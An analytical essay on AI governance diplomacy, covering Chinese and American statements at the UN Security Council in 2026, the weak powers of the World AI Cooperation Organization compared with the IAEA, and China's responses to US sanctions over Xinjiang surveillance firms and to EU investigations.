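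On 15 September, before the Security Council met, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had always supported the UN as the "main channel" of global AI governance and took AI's risks seriously, according to Zhang Weilan's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) in the Global Times. The newspaper also expected two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to brief the Council. After the meeting, The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) named executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as the industry's speakers, but no one from either Chinese company. If neither company spoke, the Council heard about frontier development from American executives, and only a diplomat spoke about Chinese AI.

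Several speakers wanted more than dialogue. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, warned of AI acting independently of human control, a danger that "none can contain alone". Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposals, including stronger verification systems (summarised in Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI.

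Fu began by complaining about market access, saying that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the rules of the market, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech. He did not name the United States, but he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported in *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), a short item on his call to keep politics out of AI, that he added that such practices serve a few powers' attempts to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony".

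He then said governments should keep improving their regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with the risks of AI, and should stop terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal gangs from misusing it. For "regulatory" he used *jianguan*, the narrower word that does not appear in the Initiative's clause on a UN institution. But he applied it to frameworks in general, and the sentence fits national regulators at least as well as an international one. On military AI, he asked countries to avoid an arms race and to leave the final decision to humans.

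The table sets Amodei's requests beside the nearest passages in the accounts of Fu's speech.

| What Amodei asked for | Nearest passage in Fu's speech | What Fu left out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons | Action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs | A ban that also binds governments |
| Common standards for testing models | Closer alignment of countries' governance rules and technical standards | Testing |
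| Stronger evaluation and verification | None reported | The whole subject |
| International reporting of serious safety incidents | Emergency response and cross-border cooperation | A duty to report |

Diplomats usually read speeches that their capitals have approved in advance, so Fu's silence on verification was probably not a reply to Amodei. Still, he had come with nothing to say about verification, which was an obvious subject for a meeting about frontier risk.

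Fu said that businesses, "especially tech giants", should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to English quotations carried by the news agency dpa-AFX. This is the only passage in the reported speech that asks anyone to accept oversight, and it applies to companies. He mentioned it alongside misinformation and hate speech, which suggests that he was thinking mainly of platforms and their content. The law could be that of each country where a company does business, as in the Initiative's clause on suppliers. A government could therefore enforce these requirements on its companies and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

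Towards the end, Fu called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus "at an early date", which he said would help protect international peace and security. He wanted the UN to be the main channel and developing countries to have more of a voice. He then invited governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that he described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. The organisation was created by an agreement signed in Shanghai rather than by a UN resolution. Beijing can therefore support the UN in principle while building up a separate institution in which it has more influence.

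### An American defence of sovereignty

Kratsios again rejected global governance, this time on grounds of sovereignty. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", repeating a line President Trump had used in the General Assembly the day before. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said a prosperous future would come from "sovereign nations", responsible companies and free people, not from a global regulator. ("Superintelligence" is the administration's preferred word for AI.) He said American legislators would regulate for the American people, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* adds that he praised "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity".

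China, the government best known for defending sovereignty in technology, asked for a global framework, while the United States cited sovereignty to refuse one. Both governments claim the principle but draw opposite conclusions from it because their interests differ, so a government's attachment to sovereignty is a poor guide to how it will vote on AI governance. Kratsios described the United States as the leader in frontier AI, and a leader has the most to lose from common limits. China is behind and under American chip restrictions, so it has more to gain from rules that apply to everyone and from a forum where it can protest against those restrictions.

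The two speeches were also closer than their tone suggests, since neither proposed a supranational regulator. Kratsios wanted every country to write its own laws. Fu wanted countries to align their laws and standards, which also assumes that each country writes its own. Kratsios and Fu disagreed about whether governments should negotiate a common framework on top of national law, and in which forum. Kratsios would accept international dialogue and the sharing of good practice, but not a process that might "drift towards global governance".

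China's calls for a framework do not show that it is ready to accept supervision and that only the United States stands in the way. While the United States refuses to negotiate, China can call for a framework without being asked to accept its terms. China is also protected in its preferred forum, the United Nations, where it can count on many developing countries in the General Assembly and on its veto in the Security Council. A framework based on "broad consensus" would give it another chance to remove any inspection clause it disliked.

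Some evidence suggests that China's concern about safety is real. Chinese ambassadors had been warning the Council about AI beyond human control since Zhang's speech in 2023, well before the incidents of summer 2026. The Chinese authorities had also issued a third version of their domestic AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. But a government that fears losing control of AI may still prefer to deal with the danger itself.

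Some of Fu's "mechanisms" could still be built without inspectors. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese research society on technology and strategy, suggested to the Global Times that the UN could host public infrastructure for reporting software vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with technical help from China and Western countries. A vulnerability service would let one country warn others of a weakness that an AI agent had exploited. This modest form of incident notification would leave each government to decide what to report.

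### What Fu said in October and November

Fu returned to the subject twice in the following two months. In a Council debate on emerging technology and security at sea on 30 October, he asked governments to strengthen their regulatory frameworks and deal with cyberattacks, data breaches and the risk of losing control of autonomous systems, the Arabic-language news site El Balad reported. He supported a UN role in improving how the world governs new technology, with developing countries taking an equal part in writing the rules.

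In the same speech he called for countries to apply the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea fully and in good faith. China is a party to that convention. In 2016 a tribunal set up under it ruled against many of China's claims in the South China Sea. Beijing refused to take part in the case or accept the result, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. China may sincerely support a set of UN rules and still reject an outside body's finding that it has broken them, so the drafters of an AI treaty would need to settle in advance who decides and on which questions.

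Fu made his next statement on 24 November, in a Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also said that no country should exploit a lead in technology to infringe another's sovereignty or meddle in its domestic politics. Beijing could plausibly apply this objection to tracking devices hidden in exported chips, for example.

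## What powers does the World AI Cooperation Organization have over its members?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Fu invited governments to join in September 2026, has very little power over its members. They owe it an annual contribution and must give at least a year's notice before leaving. A commentary on the founding agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, describes no clause that would let WAICO demand information from a member, test its AI models, visit its data centres or punish it.

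The agreement has at least 17 articles, and Magliveras discusses nine of them (2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 15 and 17). The others could include clauses on disputes or amendments. They probably don't include an inspection clause, because a lawyer describing the treaty's institutions would be unlikely to leave out something as striking as a right to enter members' facilities.

### Thirty-eight signatures

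China proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Xi took the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and by the following June Beijing was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish the organisation in Shanghai. Ten were African and twelve were Asian, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The other seven were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to a list from the Russian news site 360.ru.

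Eight more countries signed within weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam also signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These signatures brought the total to 37. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, the business news service Yicai reported.

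Signing a treaty usually shows only an intention to join. A state takes on the obligations when it ratifies the treaty or formally accepts it, which has the same legal effect. China ratified first. The Standing Committee of its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published in full. The decision contains no reservation, a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. In Russia, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, and the broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that the foreign ministry would notify China, which keeps the treaty's official records.

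Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and Chinese and Russian reports establish only two ratifications or acceptances. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the text and that the agreement takes effect on 26 November. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third state that has ratified, so the date may apply only to the decree.

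No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. None of the eight named later belongs to either group, and India and South Korea are also missing from the lists. Magliveras doubts that some Western governments will ever be interested, since the EU, for one, already has binding rules in its AI Act. He thinks the organisation's promoters are looking mainly to Asia and Africa, and possibly to Latin America.

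China is the only WAICO signatory whose companies compete at the frontier. If WAICO could inspect frontier developers, nearly all its inspections would take place in China, and it could not inspect the American laboratories that the Chinese government worries about. China would need a strong reason to write such a power into the agreement, and the other signatories, who mostly want access to AI, had little reason to insist on it.

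### Purposes, functions and the civilian limit

Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes, of which only the last concerns safety: to develop human-centred AI that is available to everyone, widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to the technology, and deal jointly with AI's risks.

Article 3 gives WAICO more practical functions. It is to run a platform that matches members who need AI with members who can supply it, and to help countries acquire skills. It is also to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, encourage joint science and open-source work, and cooperate with other international organisations. Finally, it is to promote global AI governance and bring it closer to the UN process.

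The organization's function on governance rules comes closest to regulation, but governments can align their rules by comparing drafts at a meeting. Each government still writes its own laws and decides how to apply them, as Chinese officials say it should. This function also includes exchanging good practice, which amounts to voluntary reporting, the least demanding of the six steps of oversight.

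Article 3 also confines the organisation to civilian AI. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz described the same limit when Kazakhstan's government put the document out for public comment, with a deadline one day before the signing. The limit would leave a wide gap in oversight of frontier AI, because a general-purpose model that writes hospital software may also be able to plan a cyberattack, and the same chips can train models for a company and for an army. If the Council ordered checks, a member could exempt a data centre by calling its work military.

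The International Atomic Energy Agency also promotes a civilian technology, but it has inspectors whose main task in most countries is to check whether the government has moved nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons. WAICO has nobody to check where a member draws the line between civilian and military AI.

Members have raised military matters in their speeches despite the limit. At a Beijing meeting that the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes as the organisation's first summit, Iranian foreign ministry official Mohammad Reza Ghaebi accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against Iran. He urged governments to treat the militarisation of AI with the utmost seriousness. He also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and objected to unilateral coercive measures. Both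 topics are much closer to the subjects the treaty covers.

### How the Council votes

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council consists of the member states and makes the decisions. It elects a Chairperson at its yearly plenary session, taking regional balance into account. The agreement does not define the Chairperson's powers, but Magliveras expects the Council to do so in its rules of procedure. The post could be ceremonial or have real control over the agenda.

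Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must attend before the Council can decide anything. Members first try to reach consensus. If they still disagree after exhausting every effort, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a proposal.

With 29 members, at least 20 must attend to meet the two-thirds requirement. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes in favour to reach two-thirds. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is slightly too low, because 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and the Council, like the UN General Assembly, did not count abstainers as voting. More abstentions would lower the number further.

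He also worries about what would happen if only three states had ratified. Two would make a quorum, and he writes that one vote in favour could then carry a decision. Again, this could happen only if the other member abstained. If both vote, both must agree, because two-thirds of two is 1.33. If all three vote, any two can outvote the third. His broader concern still holds, since an organisation of three states in which two could decide would be close to a bilateral arrangement.

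The table assumes that every member present votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at quorum | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for China. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, China would need twelve allies to block a proposal, whereas in the UN Security Council it can block one alone. China guards its sovereignty closely, yet it has agreed to an organisation in which others can outvote it. It may expect a friendly majority among countries that want its technology and training. It also risks little, because the functions in Article 3 let the majority make few decisions that could hurt an outvoted member.

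### Could the Council bind or inspect a member?

Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce hard law on AI: binding principles and guidelines that would need no further treaty. If it did, he argues, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are possible, but binding rules would need a legal basis, which he does not identify. When governments want an international body to bind states that voted against a decision, they normally write this into its founding treaty, as they did for the Security Council in Article 25 of the UN Charter. Without such a clause, a vote by WAICO's Council on "governance rules" would probably be only a recommendation, except on internal matters such as the budget.

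The nuclear agency has a stronger mandate than WAICO. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in southern China, describes its safeguards in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Inspectors visit sites, verify the design of facilities and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. States may also accept an Additional Protocol that allows closer scrutiny. The table compares these powers, and others in the agency's Statute, with WAICO's.

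| Power | WAICO, on Magliveras's account | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No duty to report; members exchange good practice | States under safeguards keep records and report on their nuclear material |
| Test or measure | No stated power | Inspectors take samples and verify designs |
| Visit sites | No stated power | Inspectors visit under an agreement with the host |
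| Settle disputes | No procedure described | Disputes about the Statute can go to the International Court of Justice |
| Penalise a member | No penalty described | The board can cut off assistance and report a breach to the Security Council |

WAICO's founders have given its Secretariat no task comparable to the safeguards role of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States do not have to admit the agency's inspectors just because they join, but its founders wrote safeguards into its Statute in 1956, including the right to send inspectors and the consequences of a breach, so that later agreements could draw on that authority.

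The organisation's Secretariat would have a weak argument for an implied power to inspect AI models. In 1949 the International Court of Justice accepted that the UN has powers its founders never wrote down where these are essential to its duties. The Secretariat might claim that nobody can "address AI risks" without looking at the models that create them, but members can address risks together by agreeing on standards or warning one another of incidents. The narrow reading of doubtful wording in the *Wimbledon* case would also count against the claim.

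Articles 5 and 6 do give the Council one useful power, which is that it may create subsidiary bodies as it sees fit. Iran has already asked for a department on AI ethics, and an Iranian official told the Mehr news agency that some members had received the idea well. The Council could use the same power to set up a small laboratory for testing models.

Such a laboratory could start testing China's open models without asking any government for access. It could check whether they help users with hacking or biological weapons and publish the results for members that have no testers of their own. To examine a closed model, or any model during training, it would need consent from the developer or its government each time, or a new agreement that gave consent in advance.

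### Money, membership and the exit

The firmest obligation Magliveras identifies is financial. Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts its members into ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. A member that leaves still owes any unpaid contributions. Magliveras mentions no penalty for falling behind, such as the loss of a vote.

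WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. This condition would be important if WAICO ever tested models, because a laboratory paid by an AI developer would have a reason to judge that developer's products leniently. The Council would have to decide whether to refuse the money or accept it and keep the testers independent of the donor.

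The organisation may also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services for members or outsiders. These could include testing. If Kenya, a founding signatory, wanted to use a Chinese model in its ministries, it could pay WAICO to examine the model first and make the supplier's cooperation a condition of the contract. WAICO would need no authority over China, because the supplier's obligation would come from the contract and Kenyan law, in line with the supplier clause in China's 2023 Initiative.

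Membership is open to every state. The Council must approve each application, but Article 10 sets no criteria, so an applicant doesn't need an AI law, a safety institute or a record of reporting incidents. Easy entry helps the organisation grow, but it also gives up the chance to set conditions before a state joins, when many international bodies have the most influence over that state.

To leave, a member must give written notice under Article 17 and name a date at least a year ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A year is a long time in frontier AI, where developers release new models every few months. For now, the notice period protects little except the organization's budget. But if the Council ever adopted real inspection duties, a member could not avoid them by resigning on the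 day its laboratory began a dangerous training run.

### Huang's stronger organisation

Huang would give WAICO many of the powers it lacks. He published his essay eight days after the signing but treats the organisation's form as an open question and does not discuss the agreement. He starts from the claim that AI crosses borders faster than national law does. A model trained in California can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, and developers can move to whichever country has the weakest rules. He argues that neither a single government nor a group of companies making voluntary promises can close that gap.

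He borrows from four kinds of organisation. He takes the idea of a treaty with binding duties and compliance checks from the nuclear agency, and that of standing expert committees from civil aviation and telecommunications bodies. He draws on campaign groups for the case for a civil society council, in which affected communities, developers and governments would have an equal voice. He uses the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station to show how countries can share expensive equipment for a defined task.

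For frontier AI, the most important proposal is a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility. It would have its own protocol, an additional treaty with its own voting rules, and would answer to WAICO's governing council. A Compute Resource Consortium would work the same way. Huang also wants binding standards for high-risk uses, including safety tests and compliance checks, with procedures for resolving disputes. In return, poorer members would get a technology transfer fund and access to shared computing power.

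He writes that states keep authority over AI development on their territory, but that other countries have a legitimate interest in choices whose effects cross borders. He therefore proposes that governments first sign a broad framework convention, then add protocols as they become willing to accept more. A state could join the organisation for its training programmes and stay out of the evaluation protocol until it trusted the inspectors. Because every new duty would require new consent, the proposal is hard to fault on sovereignty grounds.

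The same feature is the plan's main weakness, because the countries with the most important laboratories can stay out of the most important protocol. Huang acknowledges that conflicting interests often produce deadlock at the nuclear agency, and frontier AI divides its leading powers at least as deeply. He does not say whether developers would have to submit their models to the evaluation facility, whether testing would begin during training, or who would hold the weights during evaluation. The facility would be useful if it tested finished models that developers volunteered, but access to weights before release would make it one of the most sensitive places in the world.

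His aviation example may be more practical. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization, a country that departs from an international standard must notify the organisation of the difference. Huang credits this modest duty with creating a habit of compliance, because governments can see who has fallen short. WAICO's members could similarly require any government that declined to use a common safety test to tell the others. This would not involve laboratory inspections, but it would be a new duty, so members would have to agree to it.

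The comparison with aviation makes international oversight of AI look somewhat stronger than it is. Aviation standards also have commercial force, since an airline from a country with poor safety oversight can lose the right to fly to foreign airports. Governments could similarly block a finished AI model from their markets, but they have no equivalent leverage over a model that a developer is still training and may never sell abroad.

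### Influence without authority

The Business Times argues that WAICO does not need authority to affect how countries use AI, and warns Western readers against dismissing it as theatre. The functions in Article 3 suggest how this might work. If Chinese companies are the main suppliers on the matching platform, members will buy Chinese systems and train their officials on them. Many of those officials would then find standards agreed in Shanghai natural, and switching suppliers would become more expensive.

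Magliveras cites Basu's suggestion that Beijing will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. Dozens of governments that have already agreed on wording in Shanghai could present it as a bloc in New York or Geneva. Magliveras is unsure whether this will happen, but he thinks the UN has made poor progress on AI and expects newcomers to try to take over work he believes the UN should have done.

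The UN's leadership has been more welcoming. At the conference in Shanghai, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. Both were China's guests at a celebration of its project, so their praise is weak evidence of what the organisation will achieve. Members also have their own interests: Brazil and Indonesia want a choice of suppliers, and Article 7 gives each of them a vote equal to China's.

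This kind of influence could make verification easier by helping WAICO's members agree on what counts as a frontier model and which test results show danger. But those definitions would have limited use in the hardest cases unless American developers also used them, and the US government has no part in writing them.

The agreement is also evidence of what Beijing wants from an international body. China proposed this one, hosts it and ratified first, so it probably had more influence over the text than it has over anything adopted at the UN. China could have asked for a testing laboratory or a duty to report serious incidents, but neither appears in the articles Magliveras describes. Speed may partly explain the omission, since the signing came less than a year after the proposal and governments sign faster when a treaty imposes few obligations.

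The absence of inspections from WAICO is weak evidence that China would refuse them in a treaty with the United States. WAICO inspections would have opened Chinese laboratories to Russia, Pakistan and Brazil without giving China access to American ones. A treaty with the United States could offer that access in exchange. Guo said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South.

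## Why does Beijing call sanctions over surveillance technology interference?

Since 2019 the United States has penalised Chinese AI companies for helping the police watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Beijing calls this interference in its internal affairs. The dispute offers some evidence of how China might react to foreign oversight of frontier AI, though the two issues differ in important ways.

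Xinjiang's largest ethnic group, the Uyghurs, are mostly Muslim. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021), the region's Communist Party secretary tightened security from 2016 by setting up thousands of police kiosks, installing cameras across the region, collecting biometric data and monitoring internet use more closely. The Treasury cites estimates that the authorities have arbitrarily detained 1 million to 1.8 million people since 2017. The Chinese government describes its policy as counter-terrorism and "de-radicalization".

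### From the Entity List to camera bans

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, among them the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed them on the legal ground that they had acted against American foreign policy interests or enabled others to do so.

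Officials refuse licences for most goods by default. The licence requirement also covers resales from other countries and transfers within China, so a trader in Singapore who holds American chips needs permission from Washington to sell them to Hikvision. The committee that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

Two years later, on 10 December 2021, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, then one of the world's most valuable AI companies. Three days later the company postponed a $768 million share offering in Hong Kong (Lau, 2021, *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*). It completed the offering later that month without American investors. On 16 December the Treasury extended the ban to eight more companies, including Megvii, Yitu and the drone maker DJI. The ban covers publicly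 traded securities and does not stop anyone from buying the companies' products. The Treasury also sanctioned two officials who had led Xinjiang's government, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2021).

Other governments took narrower steps. In March 2021 the European Union, Britain and Canada sanctioned Xinjiang officials and a police bureau that was already on the Entity List. Within hours, China sanctioned European politicians, scholars and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies. In 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business, citing national security.

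The United States also cites national security for its newest restrictions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale in the country, barred new models from Hikvision, Dahua and three other Chinese manufacturers in 2022. In June 2026 it extended the ban to imports of their older models for uses such as guarding government buildings, the Greek news site Insider.gr reported. Americans may keep the cameras they own. Hikvision has challenged a related FCC decision in court. Since 13 October the FCC has also refused approval to some devices that merely contain a smart component from a company on its list. It first used the rule to block a dashboard camera and a video transmitter that both contained a chip from a Huawei subsidiary, according to The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip* (2026).

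### How good is the evidence?

In its 2019 notice, the Commerce Department gave the same reason for all 28 organisations, that they were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in Xinjiang. It did not explain what each company did. The legal standard requires only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has been or might become involved.

The Treasury's allegations of December 2021 are much more detailed:

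- CloudWalk developed facial recognition software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and alert the authorities when too many of them gathered in one place.
- Megvii developed software that could recognise a person as Uyghur and send the police an automatic alarm.
- A subsidiary of Netposa tracked more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang at one point.
- DJI supplied drones to the Xinjiang police, who used them to watch Uyghurs.

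The Treasury published these claims in a press release without the underlying documents. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported that SenseTime denied a similar allegation, that its software determined people's ethnicity. If the Treasury is right, CloudWalk and Megvii built tools for singling out minorities, while DJI sold the police a product that farmers and film crews also use. A developer of general-purpose AI would usually be in DJI's position, since the same model can sort both police files and hospital records.

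The US Treasury says CloudWalk agreed in 2018 to install a mass surveillance network in Zimbabwe, on condition that the government sent images back to China to help the software distinguish skin tones. Because Zimbabwe's government agreed, the deal respects the country's sovereignty as Beijing defines it, even though the people in the images had no part in the agreement.

### Internal affairs, pretext and containment

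The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the 2019 listings within a day. Its spokesperson Geng Shuang said that Xinjiang's affairs "brook no interference from any country" and that the region had no human rights problem, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2019). The next day, he accused Washington of using human rights as a cover and of trying to "thwart China's steady development", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2019* (2019). China Daily reported that China's Commerce Ministry objected to unilateral sanctions themselves, complaining that the United States frequently imposed them under its domestic law.

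Beijing's claim that the sanctions interfere in its internal affairs is legally weak. China has ratified UN conventions against racial discrimination and torture, so its treatment of minorities and detainees is no longer a purely domestic matter under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment. The judges in that case also declined to treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention, and refusing to sell parts to Hikvision is a milder step. Beijing has a better argument about the trader in Singapore, because Washington is applying its law to a sale between two foreign companies. But that argument is about the reach of American law, and Beijing could make it even if the dispute had nothing to do with Xinjiang.

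The accusation of pretext is harder to settle. Twenty of the 28 organisations were police bodies, which have no products to compete with American ones, so commercial rivalry cannot explain the whole list. Wilbur Ross, then the US commerce secretary, gave a reason to do with America's own exports. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* quotes him as wanting to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations".

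Washington probably had several motives for the sanctions. The listings came in the same week as high-level trade talks, American officials have since restricted the same camera makers on national security grounds, and the 2021 investment ban is part of a programme against China's "military-industrial complex". To Beijing, sanctions over human rights and over technological rivalry look much the same, since both deprive Chinese companies of parts or money.

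After the SenseTime ban, another spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, was blunter about motives, speaking of a "sinister intention of using Xinjiang to contain China" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on December 13, 2021*, 2021). Four days later, he accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on December 17, 2021*, 2021). Xi and Fu used nearly the same words about technology in 2026, so Chinese officials now apply the language of the surveillance dispute to AI in general.

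Asked at that second briefing about the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, Wang objected that the International Atomic Energy Agency had no effective way to monitor the submarines' reactors. He also asked on what authority three countries were setting standards for others, and wanted a committee of the agency, open to all its members, to look for a solution. In the same press conference, he rejected foreign judgment of Xinjiang and asked for tighter international checks on a rival's project. China had an obvious interest in hindering the submarines, but the request is hard to reconcile with a belief that such checks are inherently interference.

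### The UN report and the vote in Geneva

Washington acted alone against SenseTime, but Beijing also rejected the work of the UN's human rights office, which does not act for any one government. On 31 August 2022 the office published an assessment of Xinjiang that drew on China's own laws and official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. It concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations there and that its arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. It also described systematic, large-scale surveillance of the population, which gives some support to the American account of the region but not to the allegations against each company.

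In a formal reply of more than 100 pages, which the office published with the assessment, China defended the measures as a lawful response to terrorism. Its diplomats in Geneva said that the assessment rested on lies and interfered in China's internal affairs. Yet the office had only made findings and recommendations, which carry no penalty and involve none of the coercion that the Nicaragua judges required for an unlawful intervention.

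In October 2022 the United States, Britain and several other countries asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate the assessment. They did not ask for an investigation. The Council, which has 47 members and no vetoes, rejected the proposal by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all with Muslim majorities, voted against it. Before the vote, China's ambassador warned developing countries that they could be the next targets.

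Beijing therefore objects to UN scrutiny too, at least when China is the only country under review. China does take part in the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member answers questions about its human rights record every few years. China's most recent review was in January 2024. Chinese diplomats would probably say they accept this process because it treats all countries equally. But the review is also mild, because the government under review decides which recommendations to accept and investigators don't visit without an invitation. China's participation is therefore equally consistent with a preference for equal rules and a preference for weak ones.

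### A law against complying

After Geng's protests, the Chinese government developed legal tools against foreign sanctions and investigations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for companies, *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), describes the main ones.

| Instrument | When officials can use it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (September 2020) | A foreign company cuts off Chinese firms without a commercial reason | Limits on its trade, investment and travel to China |
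| Blocking rules (January 2021) | A foreign law unfairly restricts China's trade, typically with third countries | The Commerce Ministry forbids anyone in China to comply |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | A foreign state takes discriminatory measures against China | Counter-sanctions, and lawsuits against those who carry out the measures |
| Regulation on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction (April 2026) | A foreign state improperly extends its jurisdiction and harms China's interests | Orders not to assist, a "malicious entity" list and surprise investigations |
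| Supply chain regulation (April 2026) | Someone gathers information on supply chains in China in breach of Chinese law | Action against the people or companies involved |

China soon used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in disputes over Xinjiang. Eleven days after the SenseTime ban, the foreign ministry imposed sanctions on four members of an American government commission on religious freedom. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American research company, for collecting information on Xinjiang that Washington had used. Beijing objected to a private company supplying material to a government that imposed sanctions, so a private AI evaluator working for a foreign regulator might worry about the same treatment.

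Until 2026 Beijing retaliated mainly against small numbers of foreign companies and individuals. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that in May 2026 it began forbidding others to cooperate with foreign measures. The first order under the blocking rules, issued five years after their adoption, concerned American sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. It applies to everyone in China, including the local subsidiaries of foreign companies, even if their head office instructs them otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported that a company can ask for an exemption if compliance would cause exceptional hardship. Ji Wenhua, a law professor who has advised the Commerce Ministry, wrote in the state press that the order was aimed mainly at specific American sanctions on particular companies.

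A second order, issued two weeks later, responded to something closer to oversight. Nuctech, a state-owned Chinese company, makes X-ray scanners for airports and ports. The European Commission was investigating whether Chinese subsidies gave it an unfair advantage in Europe. In April 2024 officials inspected Nuctech's premises in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for access to employees' work email accounts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The Commission later reportedly asked Chinese banks for extensive information held in China. On 15 May 2026 China's Justice Ministry declared that the Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction and that no organisation or individual may comply with or aid the measure, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

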